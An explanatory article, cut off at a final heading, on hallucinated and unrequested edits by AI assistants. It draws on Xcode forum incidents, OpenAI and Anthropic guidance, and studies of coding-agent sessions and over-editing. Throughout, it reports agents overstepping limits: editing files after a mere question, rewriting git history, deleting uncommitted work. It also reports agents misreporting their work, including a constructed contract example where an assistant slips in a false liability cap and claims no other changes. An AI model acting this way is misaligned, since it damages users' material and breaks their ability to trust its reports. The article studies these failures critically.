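# Hallucinated and unrequested edits by AI assistants, and their effect on user trust

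## What hallucinated and unrequested edits are

An AI assistant makes an unrequested edit when it changes a user's text, code or files in a way the user's request neither stated nor needed. A hallucinated edit adds or changes content without any basis in the source material or the request, for example by inventing a sum in a contract or calling a software function that does not exist. Both occur in assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece. They matter most in agents, which are assistants that can use tools to edit files or run commands, for example, as well as write replies. An agent usually ends a task with a work report that describes what it changed, checked and achieved. If the report is also wrong, the user may have no reason to look for the change.

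In a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Integrated AI just destroys code?!*, a developer described asking a question of the AI assistant in Xcode, Apple's application for writing software. The answer was a hallucination, which the developer said was nothing new, but the assistant then applied the hallucinated changes to several files in the project. The developer had no unsaved work and could reverse the changes with git, which records versions of a project, but pointed out that it could easily have gone differently. The developer wondered whether a wrong click or key had caused the edits. Ed Ford, an Apple engineer, replied that the developer might have switched on a setting that applies changes automatically.

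According to Apple's documentation, *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode*, when the setting is off, Xcode labels the model's changes "Proposal" and the user chooses which to apply. When it is on, the changes go straight into the project. This explains how the changes reached the files, but not why a question produced changes. Part of the reason may be a set of hidden instructions that Xcode sends to the model. *ChatGPT in Xcode 26*, a post on the programming blog Swift with Vincent, reproduces them in full; the blogger intercepted them with a network-monitoring app. They tell the model to propose changes to existing code "when it makes sense", and Xcode sent them even though the user's question in the intercepted request was only "Explain this to me." The developer on the forum named no version or model, so the link to that incident is a guess. Still, a standing instruction to propose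 changes, combined with a setting that applies every proposal, is enough to turn a question into an edit.

### Three faults in one contract

In this constructed example, a user asks an assistant to fix the typo in clause 7 of a ten-page services contract. The clause requires payment "within 30 days of reciept of an invoice", and the assistant changes "reciept" to "receipt". It also changes "terminate this agreement by giving 60 days' written notice" in clause 9 to "end this agreement on 60 days' written notice", and lowers the cap on the supplier's liability in clause 12 from $250,000 to $25,000. It then writes that it has corrected the spelling in clause 7 and made no other changes.

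The rewording of clause 9 is an unrequested edit because correcting a spelling in clause 7 did not require it. It contains no invented information, and a lawyer might prefer it. The new liability cap is also unrequested, and it is a hallucinated edit as well, because nothing in the contract or the request supports the figure $25,000. *Hallucination*, a glossary entry on Addy Osmani's website, gives the software equivalents: function names that do not exist, or parameters the interface never had. Such code often compiles, just as the new clause 12 reads well.

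The assistant's closing statement makes its work report unfaithful, which means that the record of the work contradicts or does not support at least one claim in the report. Here, a diff, which shows every addition, removal and alteration between two versions of a file, would immediately contradict the statement. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, apply the term to false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. A claim to have checked something can be unsupported even if it turns out to be true by luck.

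Since the assistant did correct the typo, the episode also counts as over-editing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use that term in *When Models Edit Too Much* for a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. The idea also applies to prose, and the minimal fix here is to swap two letters.

Each of these faults can occur without the others, as some variations on the contract show. They are therefore separate faults rather than symptoms of carelessness alone.

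| The user asks the assistant to | The assistant | Its report | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the typo in clause 7 | Fixes it and rewords clause 9 without altering the meaning | Lists both changes | Unrequested edit only |
| Fill in the supplier's missing address | Inserts a plausible address that appears in none of the documents | States that it inserted an address it had not found in the documents | Hallucinated edit only |
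| Fix the typo and check every cross-reference | Fixes the typo and checks nothing | States that it fixed the typo and checked every cross-reference | Unfaithful report only |

The address is the least obvious of these. The user wanted an address there, so the edit was requested, and only its content lacks a basis. Yang and colleagues note that an agent's report can be accurate when the work is unfinished and inaccurate when the work succeeded. They also give a real case in which the agent worked on the right problem but misdescribed the result. A user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this ensured they existed. After a restart the same errors came back, because the routine the agent relied on discarded every instruction in the file that was supposed to create the tables.

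*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions when it classifies breakdowns between programmers and agents. It has separate categories for acting beyond the stated scope, writing incorrect code and misreporting the status of the work, and one episode can fall under several. It has no separate category for invented content. Incorrect code is the closest, but it fits loosely because an invented sum such as $25,000 is still well formed. If the user in the contract example had added "change nothing else", the rewording would also count as violating an explicit constraint, which is another of the paper's categories.

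These terms describe the files, the request and the report, all of which a person can inspect. They don't depend on intent, and an assistant could commit every fault in the example without anything like a wish to mislead.

### How an assistant edits

A language model produces only text, in units known as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of one. Some other piece of software has to turn that text into a changed file. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, describe the arrangement as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old version C and the new version C′ and yields a representation of the change. Patch takes the old version and that representation, and must return exactly the new version:

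Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

In whole-document regeneration, Diff represents the change as the entire new document (Diff(C, C′) = C′), and Patch replaces the old version with it. To fix one word in clause 7, the model has to generate all ten pages again. No software copies the other clauses across, so they stay the same only if the model reproduces them exactly.

When the model proposes changes to an existing file, Xcode's hidden instructions require it to "repeat the entire file, without ever eliding pieces", including the parts that stay identical. The likely reason is a habit that Cheng and colleagues call lazy coding, in which a model abbreviates with an informal placeholder such as "the rest stays as before". Software cannot reliably turn that placeholder into a patch, and saving it literally would delete everything it stood for.

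The risk of a copying mistake depends on how much text the model rewrites, and hardly at all on the size of the requested change, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. It then copies n tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a contract of 5,000 tokens and an error rate of one in 100,000, this is about 95%, so roughly one copy in twenty contains a mistake. At one in 10,000, it falls to about 61%. These rates are invented for illustration, and real mistakes probably cluster.

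In targeted replacement, the model writes a passage to find and a passage to replace it with, and ordinary software makes the swap and leaves the rest of the file alone. Line numbers can specify where the change belongs, but models are poor at producing exact numerical positions, and a wrong number can put the change in the wrong place. The alternative is an anchor, a stretch of existing text that occurs exactly once in the file. The edit fails if the model misquotes the anchor, because the software finds no match, or if the anchor occurs twice, because the software cannot determine which occurrence to change. Some tools then try again with looser rules about spaces and blank lines. The software can detect a failed edit and leave the file as it was, whereas a copying error leaves a document that looks finished.

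Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, likewise reason that targeted modifications could in principle reduce inadvertent corruption. Some risk remains, because the model can still miscopy text within the block it replaces. If "reciept" occurs in several clauses, for example, the model has to quote more of the sentence to make the anchor unique, and it may then have to reproduce that text, including "30 days", in the replacement. The method also guards only against copying errors, so it does not stop a model from issuing two extra replacements, one for clause 9 and one for clause 12. When changes run throughout a document, listing them one by one can take more text than writing the document out again.

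The model and the software must also use the same editing method. In another thread on Apple's forum, *Xcode Intelligence Chat Agent Changes Overwrite Entire File*, a developer who ran a local model in Xcode found that it frequently overwrote an entire source file with only the proposed change. This would happen if the model wrote a fragment and the software treated it as the whole file, though nobody in the thread confirmed that explanation. The Apple engineer who replied suggested moving to another agent, saying that newer models need more sophisticated tools than Xcode's built-in chat agent has.

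### Why a wrong edit differs from a wrong answer

A wrong edit is already in the user's own material, whereas a wrong answer in a chat stays there until the user does something with it. The edit does harm unless the user finds and removes it, and finding it can be hard. A false liability cap, for example, sits among clauses that the user wrote or approved, in the same typeface, so it looks as credible as they do. A deletion is even harder to notice because it leaves nothing to see. If the user misses the change, later work builds on the altered version.

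A user can get the original back only if a copy exists. At a question session during Apple's 2026 developer conference, a participant complained that git was the only way to undo an agent's changes to many files, and that beginners do not know git. Apple answered that two ways already existed. The documentation describes a button that undoes the changes made after a prompt, and a history view with a slider for stepping back through earlier prompts. The complaint still has some force, because the history view works only if the project has a git repository. Someone who edits a contract in a folder without version control may have no earlier version.

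Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so the work report often becomes the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any agent that later picks up the task. Laban and colleagues add that people who delegate editing may lack the time or expertise to review the result. Many users therefore decide from the report whether to look any further. In the contract example, the unfaithful report gives the user a reason to close the file without checking clause 12, where an honest report would have sent them within a minute.

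### Stated confidence, trust and reliance

Stated confidence is how sure the assistant says or implies it is. It can be a number ("90% sure"), a hedge ("I think that was the only misspelling") or a flat assertion ("I made no other changes"). A flat assertion implies full confidence, but this is easy to overlook because it contains no word about certainty. How much users should rely on these statements depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the assistant is right.

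Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will do what they asked and describe its work truthfully. Laban and colleagues define trust in delegated work as the expectation that the model will carry out the task faithfully without introducing errors into documents. The definition here adds truthful description because the user in the contract example could forgive the rewording of clause 9 and still mind very much being told that it never happened.

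Reliance means acting on the assistant's output, whatever the user says about trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a subjective attitude and measures reliance case by case, by whether people accept or reject the AI's advice. Overreliance is reliance on output that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes it as a behavior rather than a feeling, and says it is typically unintentional. Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting output that is correct, such as discarding the correct spelling of "receipt" along with the assistant's other edits.

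How much a user trusts an assistant does not always match how much they rely on it. A user who thinks poorly of the assistant but has a deadline in ten minutes may send the contract off unread, while another who trusts it completely may still review every diff because the firm requires it. When edits are applied automatically, the user may never be asked to accept or reject them, and relies on a change merely by leaving it in place. For example, a user who signs the contract without opening clause 12 has relied on the figure of $25,000 without seeing it.

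## Deciding which changes the user asked for

It is usually easy to check whether a user explicitly asked for a change. Whether the task needed the change can be a matter of judgment, and every count of unrequested edits depends on such judgments.

Suppose the misspelled word in clause 7 of the services contract is "Suplier", and the contract defines the company under that spelling on page 1 and uses it forty times. If the assistant corrects only clause 7, the clause will refer to a "Supplier" that the contract never defines. A sensible correction therefore changes all forty uses, even though the user mentioned only one. Similarly, when a programmer asks an agent to rename a function, the agent also has to change every line that calls it, or the program will break.

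A second, unrelated typo in clause 8 is harder to classify. The user may have thought there was only one typo, and would probably be glad to have both fixed. But the user asked about clause 7, and fixing that clause does not require changing clause 8, so correcting the second typo is an unrequested edit. The assistant could leave it alone, mention it without correcting it, correct it and say so, or correct it silently.

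### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models need to interpret specific instructions and also use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend.

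These aims can conflict, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and quotes the main passage on the conflict. A model that "follows instructions only literally" is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might react to a consequence they have overlooked, and to mention that consequence when appropriate. The model should not treat its prediction of the user's view as "a decision the user has already made."

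In the contract example, the assistant might predict, perhaps correctly, that the user would prefer the shorter notice clause. But the user hasn't chosen it, so the assistant should at most suggest it.

Mowshowitz also summarizes the Spec's guidance on following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings and ask for clarification where necessary. It should check with the user when it sees an opportunity they might want or suspects they would not endorse their own request on reflection. This guidance suggests telling the user about the typo in clause 8.

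According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a subsection, "consider context carefully", that explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants. But Mowshowitz reports that the model should not overgeneralize from context or let it override the details of a request. For example, if a user asked for plainer wording in a letter last week, the model should not treat that as a request for plainer wording in clause 9.

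OpenAI also moved a principle called "Control and communicate side effects" from the Spec's root level to its user level. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself, while a user can explicitly override user-level ones. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but adds that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. As a user-level principle, it holds until the user lifts it, for example by writing "fix anything else you find" rather than asking only about clause 7.

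Silent correction conflicts with the Spec's value of honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that fixes clause 8 but reports only its change to clause 7 falls short of this, even if the user would have welcomed the fix.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats scope similarly. It says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants a smoother essay, for instance, probably does not want its substance changed. The constitution also distinguishes the immediate request from the goal behind it. A programmer who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but does not have to fix them. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as built from rules of action and the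 constitution as built from character and virtue, but both lead to much the same behavior on the typo in clause 8, which is to mention it.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for teams that use these models, quotes OpenAI's caveat that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The guidance is also easier to apply to clear cases than to borderline ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about the hard cases. Deciding how many of the forty misspellings of "Suplier" to correct is a hard case, though a minor one.

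### Initiative and restraint

An assistant has to take some initiative because requests are incomplete. In one session that Tang and colleagues analyzed, a developer asked about a web page, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the reader moves down, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. The agent guessed wrong, but any agent that went ahead would have had to choose a design, because the request did not specify one.

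Staying strictly within the request can also be unhelpful. A human editor who saw the typo in clause 8 and didn't mention it because nobody had asked would seem obtuse. But an assistant that asks about every detail will wear the user out. Some of the complaints in the same study came from developers whose agent kept asking for confirmation after they had told it to stop.

The first argument for restraint is that unrequested edits, even good ones, add to the user's reviewing work and make bad edits harder to find. A user who asked for a two-letter correction expects a two-letter diff and can check it in seconds. If the diff contains forty changes, the user has to read all forty, and is much more likely to miss a new liability cap among thirty-nine harmless improvements.

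An assistant that makes only the requested changes also avoids undoing choices whose reasons it cannot see. The 60 days' notice in clause 9 may look long because the two sides spent a week negotiating it. Tang and colleagues found agents that over-engineered scripts after developers had asked for minimal code, for example by checking data the developer had already validated. Other agents refused to use a model available to the developer because their knowledge of models was out of date. In both cases, the agents followed plausible defaults that were wrong for the project.

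A third argument is that the decision belongs to the user, who will sign the contract or answer for the program when it fails. They may prefer a clumsy sentence they understand to a better one they didn't choose. Unlike the other two, this argument fully holds even when the assistant's version is an improvement.

A rough calculation shows how much these costs matter. Let p be the probability that the user wants an extra change. If they do want it, making it at once saves them b minutes compared with reading a suggestion and accepting it. If they don't, they spend c minutes finding and reversing it. Making the change without asking is worthwhile only if

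pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

If acting at once saves one minute and reversing an unwanted change takes ten, the assistant should be more than 91% sure the user wants the change before making it. If the software lists each change separately and the user can reject one in a minute, the threshold falls to 50%. These times are invented, and the formula assumes that the user notices the change. If they don't, c becomes the cost of the change's effects, which for the lowered liability cap could be $225,000.

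The argument for letting assistants take initiative lacks strong evidence. People probably often welcome a fix they had not thought of, but the large studies of real sessions record objections much better than gratitude.

### What programmers objected to

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 conversations, or sessions, between programmers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). Around 12,200 sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest in a command-line terminal, where the agent usually works more independently. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. Most of the records don't identify the underlying model, so the results describe coding agents over that period rather than any particular model.

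GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, supporting each with quotations. It then reviewed its own output and discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). They also read 30 whole sessions to look for valid episodes the method had missed, and rated its completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average.

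GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode by kind of breakdown. About 30% of episodes received more than one label, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

| Breakdown | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint: the agent violates an explicit rule from the developer | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent: it acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
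| Inaccurate self-report: it misstates the status of its work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project or the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Self-initiated overreach: it goes beyond the stated scope | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command or tool use | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Overreach took two main forms. In one, the agent treated a question as permission to edit. A developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent replied that it had fixed this by forcing the slides into a 4:3 format, which it wrongly called portrait (a 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall). The developer had wanted an explanation, and answered that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The Xcode incident on Apple's developer forum also began with a question that led to edits across several files.

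In the other form, the agent widened a narrow task, for example by adding infrastructure or architectural changes that nobody had requested.

Other categories also contain unrequested edits, so the 10.20% figure is not the share of episodes with such an edit. When one developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Although the agent widened a narrow task, Tang and colleagues give this as an example of a broken constraint, because the developer had set an explicit limit. Overreach also overlaps with misread intent, which appears in 39.29% of overreach episodes.

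The boundary of the largest category is also loose. In one of its examples, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration in ways that destroyed, or threatened to destroy, existing user accounts. The label requires an explicit constraint, but the description says the agent should have inferred this one once the data loss became visible. Whether the agent broke a stated rule or an obvious unstated one matters to anyone using the percentages to decide whether to write clearer instructions or improve the agent's judgment.

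#### Causes

The most common cause, at 36.49% of episodes, was a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. GPT-5.4 assigned this cause to 73.68% of the broken constraints, which explains little because breaking a constraint already means failing to follow an instruction. It also attributed 66.99% of overreach episodes to "scope overreach", which mostly repeats the name of the problem.

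In 44.10% of misread-intent episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request, as with the pagination. A clarifying question might have helped in many of these. In 41.01% of wrong diagnoses, the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project, and reading more of it might have helped. GPT-5.4 attributed 15.36% of all episodes to an unclear request, 11.11% to premature action, 4.30% to lost context from earlier in the conversation, and 2.44% to a default habit that overrode the developer's preference. It could not determine the cause of 26.85%.

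People found causes hard to judge too. The two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of 100 sampled episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer in 72%.

#### Costs and corrections

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust in the agent. They had to repeat an instruction, recheck the work or redirect the agent, but there was no material damage to the project or its surroundings. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's git history and deleting the developer's uncommitted work.

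The 90.50% figure depends on the severity label, the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in 64% of the sample (confidence interval 54% to 73%). When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had caused no damage or easily reversed damage, and on whether the log showed a resolution. Both models labeled fewer than 2% of episodes as causing hard-to-reverse damage. Severe damage therefore seems to have been rare in these sessions, but the severity labels are probably too unreliable to justify quoting the 90.50% to two decimal places.

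Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the logs. In the rest, the conversation moved on or stopped without making clear whether the problem had gone away. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came from the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.52% from the developer taking over, and 2.99% from the agent correcting itself.

These proportions partly reflect how the data were collected. An episode was counted only if a developer corrected the agent or complained, so mistakes that agents repaired before the developer said anything are normally missing. This weakens the proportions as evidence that agents hardly ever catch their own mistakes. Self-correction was more common when the software exposed the mistake, reaching 20.21% for malformed commands, which tend to return an error message at once.

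Developers took over most often after overreach, in 13.33% of cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that people find clicking an undo button easier than explaining what the agent should roll back. If so, conversation logs will miss much of the overreach, because someone who clicks undo may not write anything.

#### Editors and the command line

Broken constraints made up nearly half of the command-line episodes but about a third of those in editors, while faulty code made up a larger share in editors. Episodes were less frequent on the command line, with 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132 in editors. This lower rate doesn't show that the command line is safer, because users there tend to hand over broader tasks, so a single message may set off much more work.

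When command-line agents caused damage, it extended beyond the code more often than it did in editors. Of the damaging episodes with command-line agents, 31.03% affected the state of the project, such as when the agent committed work to the wrong branch, compared with 12.70% in editors. Effects outside the project, such as on a cloud service, occurred in 7.82% of damaging episodes with command-line agents and 1.60% of those in editors.

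The two settings involve different agents and different tasks, so the comparison can't show that the interface caused the difference. Part of the difference could have come from mixing two collections of data. Tang and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison within a single collection, and the gap in broken constraints narrowed but remained (44.75% against 32.26%).

#### Changes over time

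Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about eight per thousand user messages each month. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of these episodes, while the shares of overreach, faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank.

A growing share need not mean a growing problem. Suppose the rate falls from 100 episodes per thousand messages to 60, and broken constraints rise from 35% of them to 45%. Users then meet 27 broken constraints per thousand messages where they used to meet 35. (These numbers are invented.)

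The evidence of growth is stronger for broken constraints than for inaccurate self-reports. The share of broken constraints rose significantly both in editors and on the command line. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant. Command-line sessions contain more false reports and became more common toward the end of the period, so some of the overall increase in inaccurate self-reports may come from that shift. The shift may also account for some of the fall in the overall rate, since command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message. The separate results for each setting don't rule this out because they concern only the shares.

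Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the change in the mix. Model developers can reward code that passes its tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a constraint or described its work honestly. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study has no data on training to test it.

Problems also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. An agent may keep making the same mistake until someone fixes its source. Some projects may also be harder, or some developers quicker to complain.

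### The edits nobody complained about

The study counts only what developers objected to, so it misses every edit that nobody noticed. In the contract example, it would record an episode if the user complained about the harmless new wording in clause 9, but it would miss the dangerous false liability cap in clause 12 if the user never looked at that clause.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it affects some categories more than others. They expect developers to object in words to overreach and broken constraints, but to fix small coding errors quietly in the editor. That seems right for overreach the developer has seen, but not for a deletion in a file the developer never opened.

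The records that the second review discarded give some idea of how much overreach the study might have missed. Of these 13,778 records, 14.97% (about 2,060) described an agent doing something unrequested without any sign that the developer was dissatisfied. The study kept fewer overreach episodes than that, roughly 1,640. If it had also counted the 2,060, overreach would have made up about 20% of episodes instead of 10.20%.

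Adopting the higher figure would be a mistake, however, because the discarded records mix edits that the developer missed, tolerated or liked. Some may reflect only the model's assumptions about how an agent should behave, a bias that Tang and colleagues found when they inspected the first round of results. On the other hand, GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out actions that drew no objection, so these records are only the ones it failed to exclude, and the true number of uncontested extra edits could be much higher. Finding that number would require comparing the diffs with the requests.

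The same gap affects the trend, since a falling rate of complaints could mean that agents improved or that developers stopped looking so closely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It is a growing public collection of coding sessions, from which Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of theirs, and it records which lines of each commit (a saved version of the project) came from the agent and which from the human. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. This held even in the sessions Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The result counts against the idea that people stop objecting when they hand over more of the work, although users can object often without reading every line.

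### How often users push back, and how much code they keep

In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns, and only 44% of agent-written code survived into their commits. Tang and colleagues cite both figures, from a version with about 6,000 sessions. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts, and the results had moved. Baumann and colleagues now report pushback after 45.7% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions count as well, in sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The share of agent-written code that survives, across all the agents, is 59.4%. (The September abstract also contains the number 41%, but there it is the share of sessions that were vibe coding.)

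The increase from 44% to 59.4% does not show that agents improved by that much in five months, because the collection tripled in size and the newer sessions may come from different developers doing different work. Both versions cover people who chose to log their sessions in public. Baumann and colleagues warn that these early adopters may not be typical of everyone who uses coding agents. Around 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

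Pushback is a much broader measure than the episodes in the previous study. It covers corrections, rejections and reports that something failed, so a developer who pastes in an error message can count as pushing back even if the agent did only what was asked. Tang and colleagues found about one episode per twenty user messages in command-line sessions, most of which came from the same collection in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. One episode can include several objections, and their second review removed many weak cases, but the gap is still too large for the two numbers to be measuring the same thing. Neither can be used as the rate of unrequested edits.

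Sessions can also succeed despite frequent pushback. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate how well each session went on a scale from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that work unrelated to the user's request was one of the most common failures.

Their data also suggest why agents have so many chances to mistake a question for an instruction. Apart from a broad "other" category, the most common prompts were requests to understand existing code or behavior, at 18.2%, compared with 12.1% for requests to create new code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

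The survival figure comes from tracing lines of code instead of interpreting what people wrote, so it can reflect quiet rejections that a study of complaints would miss. Developers decided not to commit 29.8% of everything the agents wrote, which accounted for most of the loss, and the agents themselves overwrote another 8.1%. But a developer may get a better idea from seeing the code and discard it even though it matched the request exactly. The records do not distinguish these cases from those where the developer removed something unwanted.

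Survival also doesn't mean that the user wanted the code. In vibe coding sessions, 65.0% of agent-written code survived, compared with 55.9% when the human and the agent wrote the committed code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny. An unrequested line that nobody reads is committed with the rest and counts as code that the user kept.

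## Measuring and reducing unrequested changes

Complaints and discarded lines are only indirect evidence of unrequested edits. Measuring those edits directly requires knowing the smallest change that would have met the request, and in a real project there is rarely an agreed answer. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking working code themselves, so they know the smallest repair and can measure how far a model's edits go beyond it.

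They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks that come with reference solutions and tests. In each function they planted one or two small faults, for example by turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", moving a list position by one or reversing a sort. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the smallest repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines. (A token here is a keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark, not one of the fragments a language model generates.)

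### Excess edit distance

The main measure starts from Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count these in tokens, ignoring comments and formatting, and divide by the length of the longer version. The result, d, is 0 for identical functions and can't exceed 1. If C is the corrupted function, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, the excess is

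E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix changes one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model makes the same substitution but also inserts 40 tokens of input checks. Its version has 140 tokens, which gives d(M, C) = 41/140 = 0.293 and an excess of 0.283.

Excess grows more slowly than the amount of added code, because the added code also lengthens the function. Inserting 100 tokens instead of 40 would raise the excess only to 0.495. Excess also measures the size of a change, not its importance. If an assistant fixed the typo in the services contract but also lowered the liability cap, the excess would be close to zero, because the false figure replaces a single token in a document of thousands.

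Some short changes still make code harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity. The cognitive complexity score rises with each branch or loop, and rises faster when these are nested. They subtract the smallest repair's score from that of the model's repair to measure how much structure the model added.

To check both measures, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time.

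### How much models over-edit

One of the functions that Zhu and colleagues gave to 20 models had an off-by-one error, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed. Each model received the function five times, and among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't force a large edit.

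The table gives results for six models in reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem before it answers. The last two columns show the results for requests with an added instruction to keep the original code.

| Model | Passed tests | Mean excess | Passed, asked to keep code | Mean excess, asked to keep code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
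| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 89.8% | 0.094 | 89.5% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

On average, GPT-5.5 High exceeded the smallest repair by about four times as much as Claude Opus 4.7 High, yet its repairs passed less often. These averages include only repairs that passed, so each model's figure is based on a slightly different set of functions.

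#### What the models added

Five models made 8,195 passing repairs on an enlarged version of the benchmark. Nearly a third of these were no larger than the smallest repair. The most extreme 6% (530 repairs) had an excess of at least 0.5, and GPT-5.5 labeled each of them with one or more kinds of change. In 64.2% of the 530, the repairing model had added defensive code, such as broad validation or fallbacks, and in 63.2% it had rewritten the data flow, solving the task afresh instead of patching the code. It had changed the function's outputs or side effects in 34.7% and added features such as plots in 23.6%.

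GPT-5.5 itself wrote 213 of these repairs. Without them, the share with defensive code falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%, so how common each one is depends on which models are in the sample.

Changed outputs are probably the most dangerous of these additions. In one repair, GPT-5.5 saved measurements of processor use as a single list, whereas the original code wrote one record per line. The tests still passed, but any program that read the file line by line would probably fail.

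#### What triggers it

Faults in slices, which are instructions that take part of a list, led to the largest average excess, 0.353. Wrong list positions, wrong comparisons and inverted conditions also led to large edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such faults are ambiguous. If a slice stops one item early, a model may treat the fault as a failure to handle short lists and add checks for them. Difficulty does not explain the excess well, because the models repaired 87.4% of the slice faults, the highest rate for any fault in the comparison. Only 3 of the 568 faults in the main set are slice faults, so the 0.353 may be based on few distinct functions.

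Reasoning had mixed effects. With the ordinary request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but raised it slightly for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. Larger models didn't consistently produce less excess either. In one family of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, the mean excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

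### When the larger edit might be better

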